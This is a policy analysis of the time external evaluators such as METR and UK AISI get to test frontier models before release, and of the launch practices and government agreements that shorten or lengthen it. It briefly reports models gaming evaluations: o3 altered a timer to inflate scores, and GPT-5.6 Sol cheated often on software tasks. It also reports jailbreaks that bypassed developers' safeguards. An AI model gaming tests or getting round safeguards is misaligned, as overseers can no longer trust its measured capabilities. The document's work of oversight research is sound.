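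Even the longest window in the table did not leave time to fix everything. UK AISI found several jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals, and one of them evaded every layer of OpenAI's defences. OpenAI was still patching that jailbreak when it published the system card. OpenAI did somewhat better with the prompt injections. The two teams reported 47 findings, ten of which OpenAI considered notable. It changed some safeguards before release and planned others for later.

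METR had a different concern about timing. It studies dangers that can arise inside a company or after someone steals a model, so if it had found a serious risk in GPT-5, the best time to act would have been before 10 July.

### Fifteen days or three weeks for o3

OpenAI and METR published different figures for how long METR spent evaluating o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI put it at 15 days in its system card. METR wrote in its report, as miclchen quotes it, that it did the work "over only three weeks".

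Three working weeks contain 15 working days, so OpenAI may have counted only working days. The two organisations could also have used different start or end dates, and neither seems to have explained the difference. If OpenAI meant calendar days, METR had about 11 working days instead of 15. Start and end dates in the system card would have removed the doubt.

TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it tested o3 in "a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds, or harnesses. METR expected that more elicitation effort could produce higher scores. It still caught o3 cheating. In one task, where the model had to make a piece of code run faster, it tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by altering the timer.

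METR's shorter evaluations had supported weaker conclusions. METR had access to o1-preview for six days and to o1-mini, a smaller model released alongside it, for 12 days before testing ended. It found that neither outperformed the best public model it had tested, but it could not confidently set an upper limit on their capabilities. According to OpenAI, METR ran "quick experiments" during its seven days with GPT-4.5, using a scaffold tuned for a different model, o1. The results seemed consistent with OpenAI's own benchmark scores, which METR used to strengthen its findings.

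METR was willing to say that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose several serious risks, and that this would probably remain true after some further development. METR had extra weeks for this evaluation, but OpenAI had also changed what it shared. METR saw some of the model's reasoning and received answers to background questions about its training, and it said those answers gave it much more confidence than in earlier evaluations. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, attributed the improvement to better access and better evaluation science. The published record does not show how much the extra time contributed.

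### How long evaluators had the final version

Evaluators had most of their documented time with versions that were not yet final. METR published a dated log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the time it had with the final version can be calculated.

| Date in November 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tue 4 | METR receives an early checkpoint |
| Wed 5 | METR gets access to the checkpoint's visible reasoning and sends OpenAI questions about the model |
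| Fri 7 | METR receives another checkpoint |
| Mon 10 | OpenAI answers the most critical questions |
| Tue 11 | METR learns that the checkpoint of 7 November counts as final |
| Wed 12 | METR learns that a bug may have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally repeat its tests |
| Fri 14 | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |
| Wed 19 | METR's report appears |

METR had the final checkpoint for 12 calendar days (eight business days) before 19 November. But it did not learn that the checkpoint was final until the fifth of those days, and on the sixth it learned of a bug that might have made its results wrong. The results in METR's report date from after the bug notice, except those clearly labelled as coming from an early checkpoint. Counting the day of the notice, METR had three working days to collect new data and send a preliminary report, and another two before publication.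 METR accurately describes the evaluation as lasting two weeks, but that description gives little idea of these constraints.

Repeating the tests so quickly required a fast connection. METR allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest budget it had used, and searched 385 runs for signs of cheating. If every run had used its full budget, the total would have been 12.3 billion tokens, which would have taken more than eight days at a million tokens a minute. METR found that the model gained little beyond 5 million tokens per attempt. At that budget, the same runs would take about 32 hours, which just about fits into three days if nothing goes wrong.

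The report also describes what METR could not fit into the available time. METR could not compare its own scaffold exactly with OpenAI's Codex scaffold because it was unable to run both on the same tasks. It examined visible reasoning in only 81 transcripts, some from the early checkpoint, and drew no confident conclusion from so small a sample. It was less tentative about its main conclusion, that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5. That judgment relied partly on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not independently verified.

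An evaluator with access to the final model may still be unable to measure its abilities reliably. In June 2026, METR (2026) had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's final checkpoint, to a version without guardrails and to the model's unedited reasoning. The model cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) if those attempts were excluded. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement, and based its reassuring judgement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI. METR does not give the dates or length of its access, so readers cannot tell whether a few more weeks would have allowed it to rewrite the tasks that the model exploited.

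Some early checkpoints differ from the final model more than others, and o3 is an extreme example. In December 2024, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark, tested a preview of o3 that scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with much more. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, it confirmed to ARC Prize that the public model was a different one. For instance, the preview handled only text, while the released model could also work with images. The December results were therefore not results for the model the public could use, although these were not safety tests and four months is a much longer gap than most evaluators face.

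### What testers told the press

Testers have also complained to journalists that they are getting less time. The best-known report appeared in the *Financial Times* on 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3. According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate its models, and that testing had become less thorough, with fewer resources. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* repeats the newspaper's comparison with GPT-4, which was tested for six months.

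OpenAI had committed to testing for misuse with specially trained versions of its models, which requires custom datasets and outside experts. The *Financial Times* also reported that the company had done this only for older, less capable models. In the same report, a former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the models that people would use.

OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. It added that no common rule required tests on specially trained versions, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the newspaper that OpenAI had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are" (quoted in TechBriefly, 2025).

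The claim about automation is plausible for running the tests, but less so for interpreting the results. An outsider would need results from both checkpoints to judge how similar they were.

"Six months" and "just days" also measure slightly different things, since six months was the length of GPT-4's whole testing programme and "days" was how long particular testers had. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch, but miclchen found no figure for how long any of them had the model. Outside testers as a group worked on GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, for roughly two and a half months before its launch in May 2024. The closest equivalent for GPT-5 would be the length of the whole programme, in which more than 400 outside testers and experts did over 5,000 hours of work, but OpenAI does not give that length in the system card.

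"Just days" does not describe every o3 evaluation, since METR had at least 15 days. The eight sources included people from inside and outside OpenAI, and some of them may have had much less time than METR. Their accounts are good evidence that people close to the testing felt rushed, but they cannot form a row of the table.

Fifteen months later, in July 2026, some outside evaluators made a similar complaint about the industry generally. They told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they were getting far less time before releases, in some cases days instead of weeks. They also said they often shared a single connection to a model with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits.

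Such sharing can drastically shorten the working window without changing any date in the table. If ten organisations split the faster connection in the earlier illustration, each would have only the slower speed and would need 11 days for about a day's runs. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports that Apollo Research's access to the model's internal reasoning was rate-limited, but does not give the size of the limit.

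Money also limits testers, and an evaluator that cannot afford better tests will not get much out of an extra week. Chris Canal, the chief executive of the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test using serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

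Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the windows are short and the connections limited because the work is voluntary. Evaluators depend on companies for access to private models, so they have to "stay on their good side". If that is right, some testers with legitimate complaints probably keep quiet, and most who do talk leave out the model's name and the number of days. METR says it understood that OpenAI was reviewing its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol for confidential information, and that it changed none of its conclusions because of the review.

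### Whether the time has declined

The table shows no general decline in the time evaluators were given. Short windows are not new, since METR had only six days with o1-preview in September 2024. It makes sense to look for a trend within one evaluator's work at one company, because METR's software tasks and UK AISI's attacks on safeguards need different amounts of time.

METR's evaluations of OpenAI's models form the longest series. Over about a year, METR's time rose from six days for o1-preview to seven for GPT-4.5, 15 days or three weeks for o3, and about three weeks for GPT-5. It then fell to ten days before the preliminary report for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The series has no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a modest improvement on a model that METR had studied three months earlier, with many of the same tests and questions. It is reasonable to spend less time on such a model,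 so the drop is not necessarily a sign of lower standards.

UK AISI's experience with Anthropic looks worse. The institute had at most five business days for Claude Sonnet 4.5, six or seven for Claude Opus 4.5 and three for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic described the arrangements for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". In September 2026, Anthropic did not provide Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI before launch. But the three measured windows fall within about five months, and the first was already short. CAISI had a week for both Opus models, so the reduction for Opus 4.6 did not apply to every evaluator.

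Missing cases could change either picture. Charnock and colleagues mention that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier Anthropic model, also had only a week, but miclchen's list omits this case. METR estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon, yet its list of reports has no entry for that model. The known cases could be biased toward either long or short windows. Developers have an incentive to publish generous windows, while evaluators are most likely to mention a window's length when it was too short and they want to qualify their results. When an evaluator never received a model, there is usually no duration to record, so an average of the known windows excludes cases where evaluators had no time at all.

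The case is better that evaluators can now do less of the necessary work in the same number of days. METR used its highest token budget to date on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and a year later a typical run of UK AISI's hardest cyber test on GPT-6 Astra took more than 42 hours. Models that cheat or recognise a test add work that evaluators of o1-preview mostly did not face. Better software and experience offset some of this, as Barnes said of GPT-5, but nobody has measured the net effect. Still, an evaluator given a week both in 2024 and now could truthfully tell a reporter that it has less time than it used to, relative to the job.

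The testers who spoke to Axios may also be right about their own cases. The table has only one entry between February and July 2026, SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5, and no entry for SecureBio a year earlier to compare it with. Developers have the missing dates and could publish the first and last day of each outside evaluation in the system card without revealing anything about the model.

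## How quiet, surprise and staggered launches shorten testing

External evaluators usually work in the last weeks before a launch, so they tend to lose time when a developer changes its plans. The developer may hurry to match a rival, try the model on the public under a code name, or call it a preview and report on its safety later. It may also alter the model after the tests, or publish it for download before outsiders have examined it. Most of these practices leave evidence that an outsider can find. A staged release can shorten or lengthen testing, depending on what has to happen before each new stage.

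### Launches timed to a rival

A developer can move a launch date more easily than it can speed up training. Suppose it plans 15 working days of external testing between the end of training and the launch. The evaluator needs two days for set-up and three at the end for reporting and the developer's response, which leaves ten for tests. Then a competitor announces a model, and the developer brings its launch forward by five working days. Set-up, reporting and the response still take five days, so cutting the window by a third halves the time for tests, from ten days to five. If training also finishes three days late, only two days of tests remain.

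The best-known case is OpenAI's o3, whose testers complained to the *Financial Times* in April 2025 that they had only days. According to The Decoder's summary, the newspaper's unnamed sources said that OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Their account of the motive does not establish that OpenAI moved the date of o3 in particular. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, that she thought the pressure to be first and fastest had grown across the industry and that safety standards were falling as a result.

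Rival launches that fall close together give outsiders only weak evidence that a company hurried. Anthropic and OpenAI both released models on 22 September 2026, but the date alone does not show whether either did so, and METR evidently had early access to one of the models. Better evidence would be a launch date that the developer gave its evaluators and then brought forward, or an evaluator's list of tests it planned but had to drop.

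### Public tests under a code name

Some developers let the public use a model before saying they made it. They can do this on comparison sites, where users vote on answers from unnamed models, or on routing sites, which pass users' requests to many companies' models through one connection. The developer gets feedback from people who don't know whose model they are judging. But because the model is already in public use, pre-release testing ends before the launch date given in the press release.

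OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 publicly under code names before releasing it. On 3 April 2025 the routing service OpenRouter offered a free model called Quasar Alpha, the first time it had given all its users access to an unreleased model. OpenRouter described it in *“Stealth” model* (2025) as a prerelease from an unnamed laboratory and warned that both OpenRouter and the laboratory would log every prompt and answer. On 14 April, OpenRouter confirmed in *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025) that Quasar Alpha and a second code-named model, Optimus Alpha, had both been tests of GPT-4.1.

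The public therefore had the model for 11 days, seven of them business days, before its official release. Anyone who counts an evaluator's access window up to 14 April wrongly includes those days. According to *Quasar Alpha*, a post by Kilo, which makes a coding assistant, the model quickly became the most used on OpenRouter for programming.

Kilo also worked out that OpenAI had probably made Quasar, because the identifiers attached to the model's calls to outside tools had the same format as OpenAI's. Such clues don't always identify the maker. Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* describes Hunter Alpha, an anonymous model that appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March 2026 and that developers suspected was from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In Reuters' tests, the chatbot's replies described it as a Chinese model, but such replies are poor evidence of who made a model.

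A later case shows how large these tests can be. Ox Alpha appeared on 20 August 2026, and OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026) identifies it as GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Before its identity was revealed, *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, an article in the newsletter Data Points, linked the model to DeepSeek in its headline. The article says the free allowance was 100 trillion tokens a day for a week. That would cover more than a million attempts a day at UK AISI's hardest cyber test, at the rate GPT-6.2 Astra used tokens in it.

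An external evaluator can test a code-named model like any other user, but has no helpful-only version and no known developer to contact about a dangerous result. OpenRouter says that it only passes on requests and is not the model's developer or owner. It could presumably forward a warning, but this would take time, and the model would stay in use meanwhile.

The developer may still have run its tests, and an evaluator may have had access to GPT-4.1 or GLM-5.3-Flash under a confidentiality agreement long before the public did. To check whether an evaluator had early access, an outsider needs the date of the first anonymous listing, which the routing site usually keeps, and the dates of the evaluator's access, which only the developer or the evaluator can supply.

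### Previews, experiments and models that are "not frontier"

A developer can also release a model under its own name but treat the release as provisional. If company policy ties the full safety report to "general availability", a public preview can run for weeks before the report is due. The developer then has no deadline to finish or document the tests before the public starts using the model.

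Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview in late March 2025 and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, Google's term for a system card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming", but did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government institute had tested it.

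Google published its six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, three weeks after releasing the model. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available. Fortune reported that Google rejected the suggestion that it had broken its public commitments as "inaccurate". A longer report followed in late June.

The dispute continued in August, when 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of a breach of trust. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the company's reply that UK AISI and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. Google finally said the institute had tested the model, but not when. Its reply would be true even if UK AISI had begun in May, after weeks of public use. The lawmakers had asked Google to publish exact testing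 timelines and to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible.

Transformer argued at the time that, without a model card, outsiders had no idea whether Google had done any safety evaluations. Google said it had, so it is more precise to say that outsiders could not check. A late report does not prove that the tests were late or short.

OpenAI gave a different reason for publishing no safety report on GPT-4.1. According to Nolan, the company argued that it was "not a frontier model" because o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. This is partly reasonable, since evaluators have limited time and a weaker model probably adds little danger if the developer has thoroughly tested a stronger one. But OpenAI released those two stronger models two days after GPT-4.1, and 13 days after Quasar Alpha appeared, so the argument holds only if OpenAI had largely finished testing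 them when it released GPT-4.1. The company also claimed that they were better on many benchmarks, not all, and a model with weaker reasoning can still have weaker safeguards.

Calling a release a "preview" doesn't force a developer to delay its safety report. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 a "research preview" and still published a system card describing the tests it had done before release. Anthropic published a long card for Claude Mythos Preview on the day it announced the model. Google has apparently improved. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 18 November 2025 and 19 February 2026 as the dates of the last updates to the cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google launched the models on those days, so both cards must have been available by then. The clearest gap in 2026 came from code-named previews, since users of Ox Alpha could hardly look up a safety report without knowing who the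 developer was.

An outsider can spot this kind of release by comparing the date on the card with the first day people outside the company could use the model. Outsiders also have reason to question the developer if the card promises fuller results later or doesn't name the external evaluators, or if the launch post calls the model both "experimental" and the best in the world.

### Changes after the tests

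A developer may give evaluators plenty of time and then release a different version of the model. UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview are a rare case where the same evaluator published results for two versions. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers an earlier checkpoint, which finished The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts. The checkpoint never completed Cooling Tower, a second range that imitates industrial control systems, because it got stuck on the ordinary computer network there.

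After publishing those results, the institute received a newer checkpoint. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. The institute concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimate of what the best systems can do.

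With so few attempts, luck might account for some of the gap. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, the newer one would still do at least this much better almost one time in five on The Last Ones and about one time in ten on Cooling Tower. But other evidence also suggests that the newer checkpoint is more capable. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks. It puts the newer checkpoint roughly seven months ahead of the trend, though with a wide margin of error (three to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead, and the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was about level with GPT-5.5.

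Epoch AI identifies the stronger version as the one that Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. If that is right, UK AISI got the final version only after the release, so it had no time to run these cyber tests on it beforehand. Its published results were accurate for the checkpoint it had, but they understated the capabilities of the version the partners were using. Some commentators concluded from results like these that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, but Epoch AI points out that they were talking about a different version.

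The slowest tests are especially likely to be run on an outdated version of the model. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots of Mythos Preview, but ran expert red-teaming and studies with human participants on an earlier snapshot because they took longer. It then used the automated scores to check that the earlier snapshot's dangerous abilities were comparable to those of later ones. This method is reasonable when the automated tests can still detect improvement, but Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview had saturated many of its most objective tests, which makes the comparison less reassuring. Anthropic also discovered oversights late in its evaluation that could have led it to underestimate the model.

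Words such as "snapshot", "checkpoint" and "early version" in a system card suggest that the model may have changed between testing and release. Readers can settle whether it did by comparing the identifier of the version each evaluator tested with that of the released version. Without these identifiers, a jump in the same evaluator's scores after launch may be the only clue.

### Weights that nobody can recall

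A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. A developer that keeps them on its own computers can change the model's safeguards or switch it off. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can copy the model, run it and remove its safeguards. If evaluators find a problem a week later, they can still warn people, but the developer cannot recall the copies.

Anthropic's Fable 5 shows how quickly a developer can withdraw a hosted model. Anthropic launched it on 9 June 2026, and on 12 June the US government ordered the company to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to the company statement quoted in Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Simon Willison, a programmer, had a script greeting Fable 5 about once a minute, and his published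 log shows the first failure at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Access returned on 1 July.

Nobody could have done this with Llama 4, whose weights Meta released on Saturday 5 April 2025. Nolan says its model card was about as brief as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and safety researchers criticised it too. Outsiders therefore had little information about how much testing came before the release. Their later findings could influence Meta's next model or persuade companies that host Llama 4 to add filters, but people who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

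Once a model's weights are published, evaluators can run as many tests as their hardware allows, retrain the model to see what its safeguards conceal, and work without the developer logging anything. They may therefore learn more about an open model in the month after its launch than about a closed one in the month before. But attackers can start on the same day. A developer that plans to publish weights could host the model first and let evaluators test it while the developer can still withdraw it.

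Outsiders can easily spot this pattern because download sites show when the files appeared. If the weights, the announcement and the first mention of any outside evaluation all have the same date, it is reasonable to ask when the evaluators received the model. They may have had access even if the developer doesn't mention them.

### The staged release of Claude Mythos Preview

A staged release can hide or ease several of these problems. If a company counts testing time up to general release, its first customers may be using a model that no outsider has finished testing. Counting this way would treat weeks of public use of Gemini 2.5 Pro as "pre-release". But if the first group is small, and the company widens access only when the findings justify it, evaluators get more time than they would with a single launch.

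Anthropic's Mythos models went through four stages in 2026.

| Date | Who could use a Mythos model | Days since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff | 0 |
| 7 April | About 50 partner organisations | 42 |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, once each met security requirements | 98 |
| 9 June | The general public, as Claude Fable 5 | 105 |

Before the first stage, Anthropic's own staff spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's systems. The company had never required such a review before internal use. On 7 April it gave the model to partners for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists companies including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Government bodies and other outside groups also tested the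 model, and Anthropic says it considered their results in its risk assessment.

If an evaluator had received the model on 24 February, the earliest date in the table, it could correctly describe its access window as 42 days, counting to when the first partners got the model, or 105 days, counting to general release.

The second stage did add useful time. For two months, Anthropic limited access to organisations it had chosen, while UK AISI tested the stronger checkpoint and found that it could complete both ranges. The partners also learned things that a laboratory test might miss. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, for instance, noticed that the model could chain several minor bugs into a serious attack. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone on 7 April, the public would have had it before these findings were made.

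It is less clear that the findings determined when the next stage began. In April, Anthropic said that wider access would depend on better safeguards, which is the right kind of condition. On 2 June, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general release. A week later it released Fable 5 and called its new safeguards robust enough. Perhaps the work was nearly finished on 2 June and the company did not want to promise anything. But Anthropic both set the condition and judged whether it was met, and outsiders cannot tell from the public statements what changed in those seven days.

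Fable 5 is also newer than Mythos Preview, the model that partners had been using since April. It is the same underlying system as Mythos 5, with filters called classifiers that detect risky requests and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Evaluators learned a good deal from the two months with Mythos Preview about what such a model can do, but much less about whether Fable 5's classifiers would work, because the partners were using the earlier model for cyber defence under restrictive terms.

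External testers had mixed results against those classifiers. Anthropic reports that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, produced no universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request) in over 1,000 hours. However, UK AISI made progress towards one in what Anthropic calls a "brief initial testing window". That is worrying for such a short test, and a longer one would have shown whether the institute could complete the jailbreak. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and would block some legitimate work at first (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Broad filters do reduce the risk, but UK AISI was already making progress towards bypassing them.

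So the staged release allowed more time to learn about the Mythos models' abilities, but UK AISI had only a short time with the public version's safeguards. To judge whether staging helps, an outsider can ask what must happen before the next group gets access, and whether that group will get the same model. Some stages have nothing to do with safety. For example, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for two weeks, then remove it until the company had enough computing capacity. That plan gave evaluators no reason to expect a pause for their findings.

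By July the developers may no longer have controlled the release stages alone. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of companies receiving their most capable cyber models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disputed that.

### Which reasons for secrecy rule out telling an evaluator

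Developers have understandable reasons for keeping a launch quiet. Most are reasons not to tell the public, and they don't apply to an evaluator that keeps the information confidential.

Leaks are the most obvious worry. Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos* (2026), a commercial guide to the model, reports that news of Mythos got out by accident on 26 March, 12 days before the announcement. Every extra person who knows about a launch makes a leak a little more likely, but a large launch already involves many people. Anthropic had spoken to a long list of partners before it named them on 7 April. A small team at an institute that uses code names and restricted lists adds little to that risk. The notice can also leave out most of what would interest a journalist, including the product's name and benchmark scores. An evaluator preparing staff and software needs a likely date, a rough idea of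 how large the change is and the dangers to test for.

Competition looks like a stronger reason for secrecy, because a rival that learns the date can launch first. Still, a developer can share an unreleased model with a competitor when it wants to. Google, which sells competing models, was one of Anthropic's launch partners for Mythos Preview. The two companies had a commercial reason to cooperate that an evaluator lacks, because Google Cloud also sells access to the model. Early customers get access too, and the payments company Stripe tried Fable 5 on a codebase of 50 million lines before the public launch. It would be hard to explain why a government institute couldn't keep the same secret as a customer.

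Getting unbiased feedback is a sensible reason to use a code name, but a developer can do so and still give external evaluators notice. A fair comparison requires that users not know who made the model, and telling the evaluators doesn't affect that.

Security concerns apply more to giving evaluators access to a model than to giving them notice of its release. Sending the weights to another organisation creates another place they could be stolen from, but evaluators can usually test a model that stays on the developer's computers, and telling them a release date doesn't involve sharing weights. If a model is unusually good at breaking into computers, announcing this early might help attackers prepare, which is a reason to tell an institute in confidence so that it can prepare its tests and warn the people who defend against such attacks.

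A government order can block external testing that a confidentiality agreement would otherwise allow. The American directive of 12 June barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the two Anthropic models, so a British evaluator could not lawfully have tested them while it applied. The terms Anthropic described covered access, so the company might still have been free to tell UK AISI when it hoped to restore the models, though a developer's lawyers would probably want to check first.

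Confidentiality also can't prevent testing from delaying a launch. A company that wants to answer a rival's surprise launch within three days cannot give even a discreet evaluator two weeks' notice, because it did not know two weeks earlier that it would launch. It can give a provisional date and update it, or have evaluators test the model before it needs to be ready. If it still wants to be free to launch at three days' notice, it is objecting to the delay, and keeping the date secret would not help.

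## Access agreements with the UK and US government institutes

No public agreement between an AI developer and the British or American institute guarantees the testers a minimum number of days. Britain relies on developers' goodwill. The American agreements promise access before release but don't specify how long before. An executive order that President Donald Trump signed in June 2026 is the only one of these documents that gives a number, and that number is a maximum. Three months later, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had tested them. That request could take testing time away from the British institute even if no agreement changes.

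| Arrangement | What the public knows about timing | What remains secret or unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| UK summit promises, 2023 | Governments help test models before and after release | Number of days; version tested |
| UK partnership with Anthropic, February 2025 | As announced, it concerns public services and science | Any testing schedule |
| US agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024, later renegotiated | Access to major new models before and after release | Number of days; the new terms |
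| US agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Testing before release | Number of days |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Up to 30 days before a planned release to "trusted partners" | Any minimum; any period before public release |
| Framework under that order, August 2026 | Nothing official beyond the order | The whole text |
| Reversal of the US-first request, October 2026 | Developers may again give UK AISI early access | Number of days; how long the permission lasts |

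### British promises and practice

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, governments and leading developers agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. These promises did not specify a number of days or how close to the finished product a model had to be, so a company could have kept them by handing over an early checkpoint the night before a launch.

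Politico reported in April 2024 that UK AISI still lacked pre-release access to most of the leading developers' models, with Google DeepMind a partial exception. In June 2024, Anthropic announced that the institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch, and such tests later became fairly regular.

The British government has also signed broader memoranda with developers. According to Fortune (2025), the government and Anthropic agreed in February 2025 to explore using AI in public services and scientific research. The government signed a similar memorandum with OpenAI that July. These partnerships don't secure testing time, though they may keep the two sides on good terms. A year after the Anthropic deal, UK AISI had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6.

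Access is still voluntary, and the government has little recourse when a developer withholds a model. After Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the Cabinet Office responded publicly that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic" (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The government has good reason not to criticise developers publicly, because it depends on their goodwill for access to future models.

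The institute's staff can find serious problems quickly when they have access. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the institute's red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. An evaluator could do this even in a very short window, but the developer would still need time to repair the safeguards and let the testers try again, and the voluntary arrangements don't reserve any time for that.

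### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes their central promise, that the institute would receive access to major new models "prior to and following their public release".

The agreements promised access "prior to" release, which a single day's access would satisfy. The word "major" leaves room for argument about whether updates and previews count. The promised access after release is useful because an evaluator that runs out of time can keep working. The agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests, and they did not include other frontier developers.

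In practice, CAISI had about a week each with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. There is no comparable figure for OpenAI.

The Commerce Department added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its access agreements in May 2026. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson says the older partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic are continuing under "updated MOUs", or memoranda of understanding. The parties had renegotiated these, but it is unclear from the announcement whether the new terms gave CAISI more days for testing, fewer or the same number. A developer or the department could settle this by publishing the relevant clause.

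### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview had alarmed officials and banks. The text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process with several steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
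2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it, under rules on confidentiality and security.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The order does not authorise compulsory licences or approval before release. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's client guide, confirms that developers still decide when to launch. It also advises them to expect careful negotiation over how long any testing window lasts.

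That negotiation matters because government access lasts "for a period of up to 30 days", with no minimum, so even one day would comply with the order. The limit protects participating developers from an endless review, but evaluators could still be rushed. Thirty consecutive days contain 20 to 22 business days, so the American maximum is about the same as the 20 business days that the EU's code sets for most evaluations.

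According to a CNN story in Style Magazine, *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*, a draft from May called for a much longer review of 90 days, or 64 to 65 business days. Many companies wanted less time because models were developing so quickly. Their concern was reasonable because, at the rate UK AISI estimated in February 2026, 90 days is more than half the time it would take for the length of the cyber tasks models could do to double. Trump had called off an earlier signing hours before it was due. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, attributes the withdrawal of the earlier version to concerns about American competitiveness.

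The 30 days come before the date on which developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", which may be much earlier than the public release. Claude Mythos Preview went to partners on 7 April, so a full 30 days would have begun on 8 March. The general public got a Mythos model on 9 June, 63 days after the partners did.

Testing this early lets the government examine a dangerous model before dozens of companies have it and a leak or an insider at one of them becomes a risk. But the developer may not yet have built the safeguards for the public version, such as the filters in Claude Fable 5. A developer could therefore give the government all 30 days and still leave it no time to test the version that most people will use.

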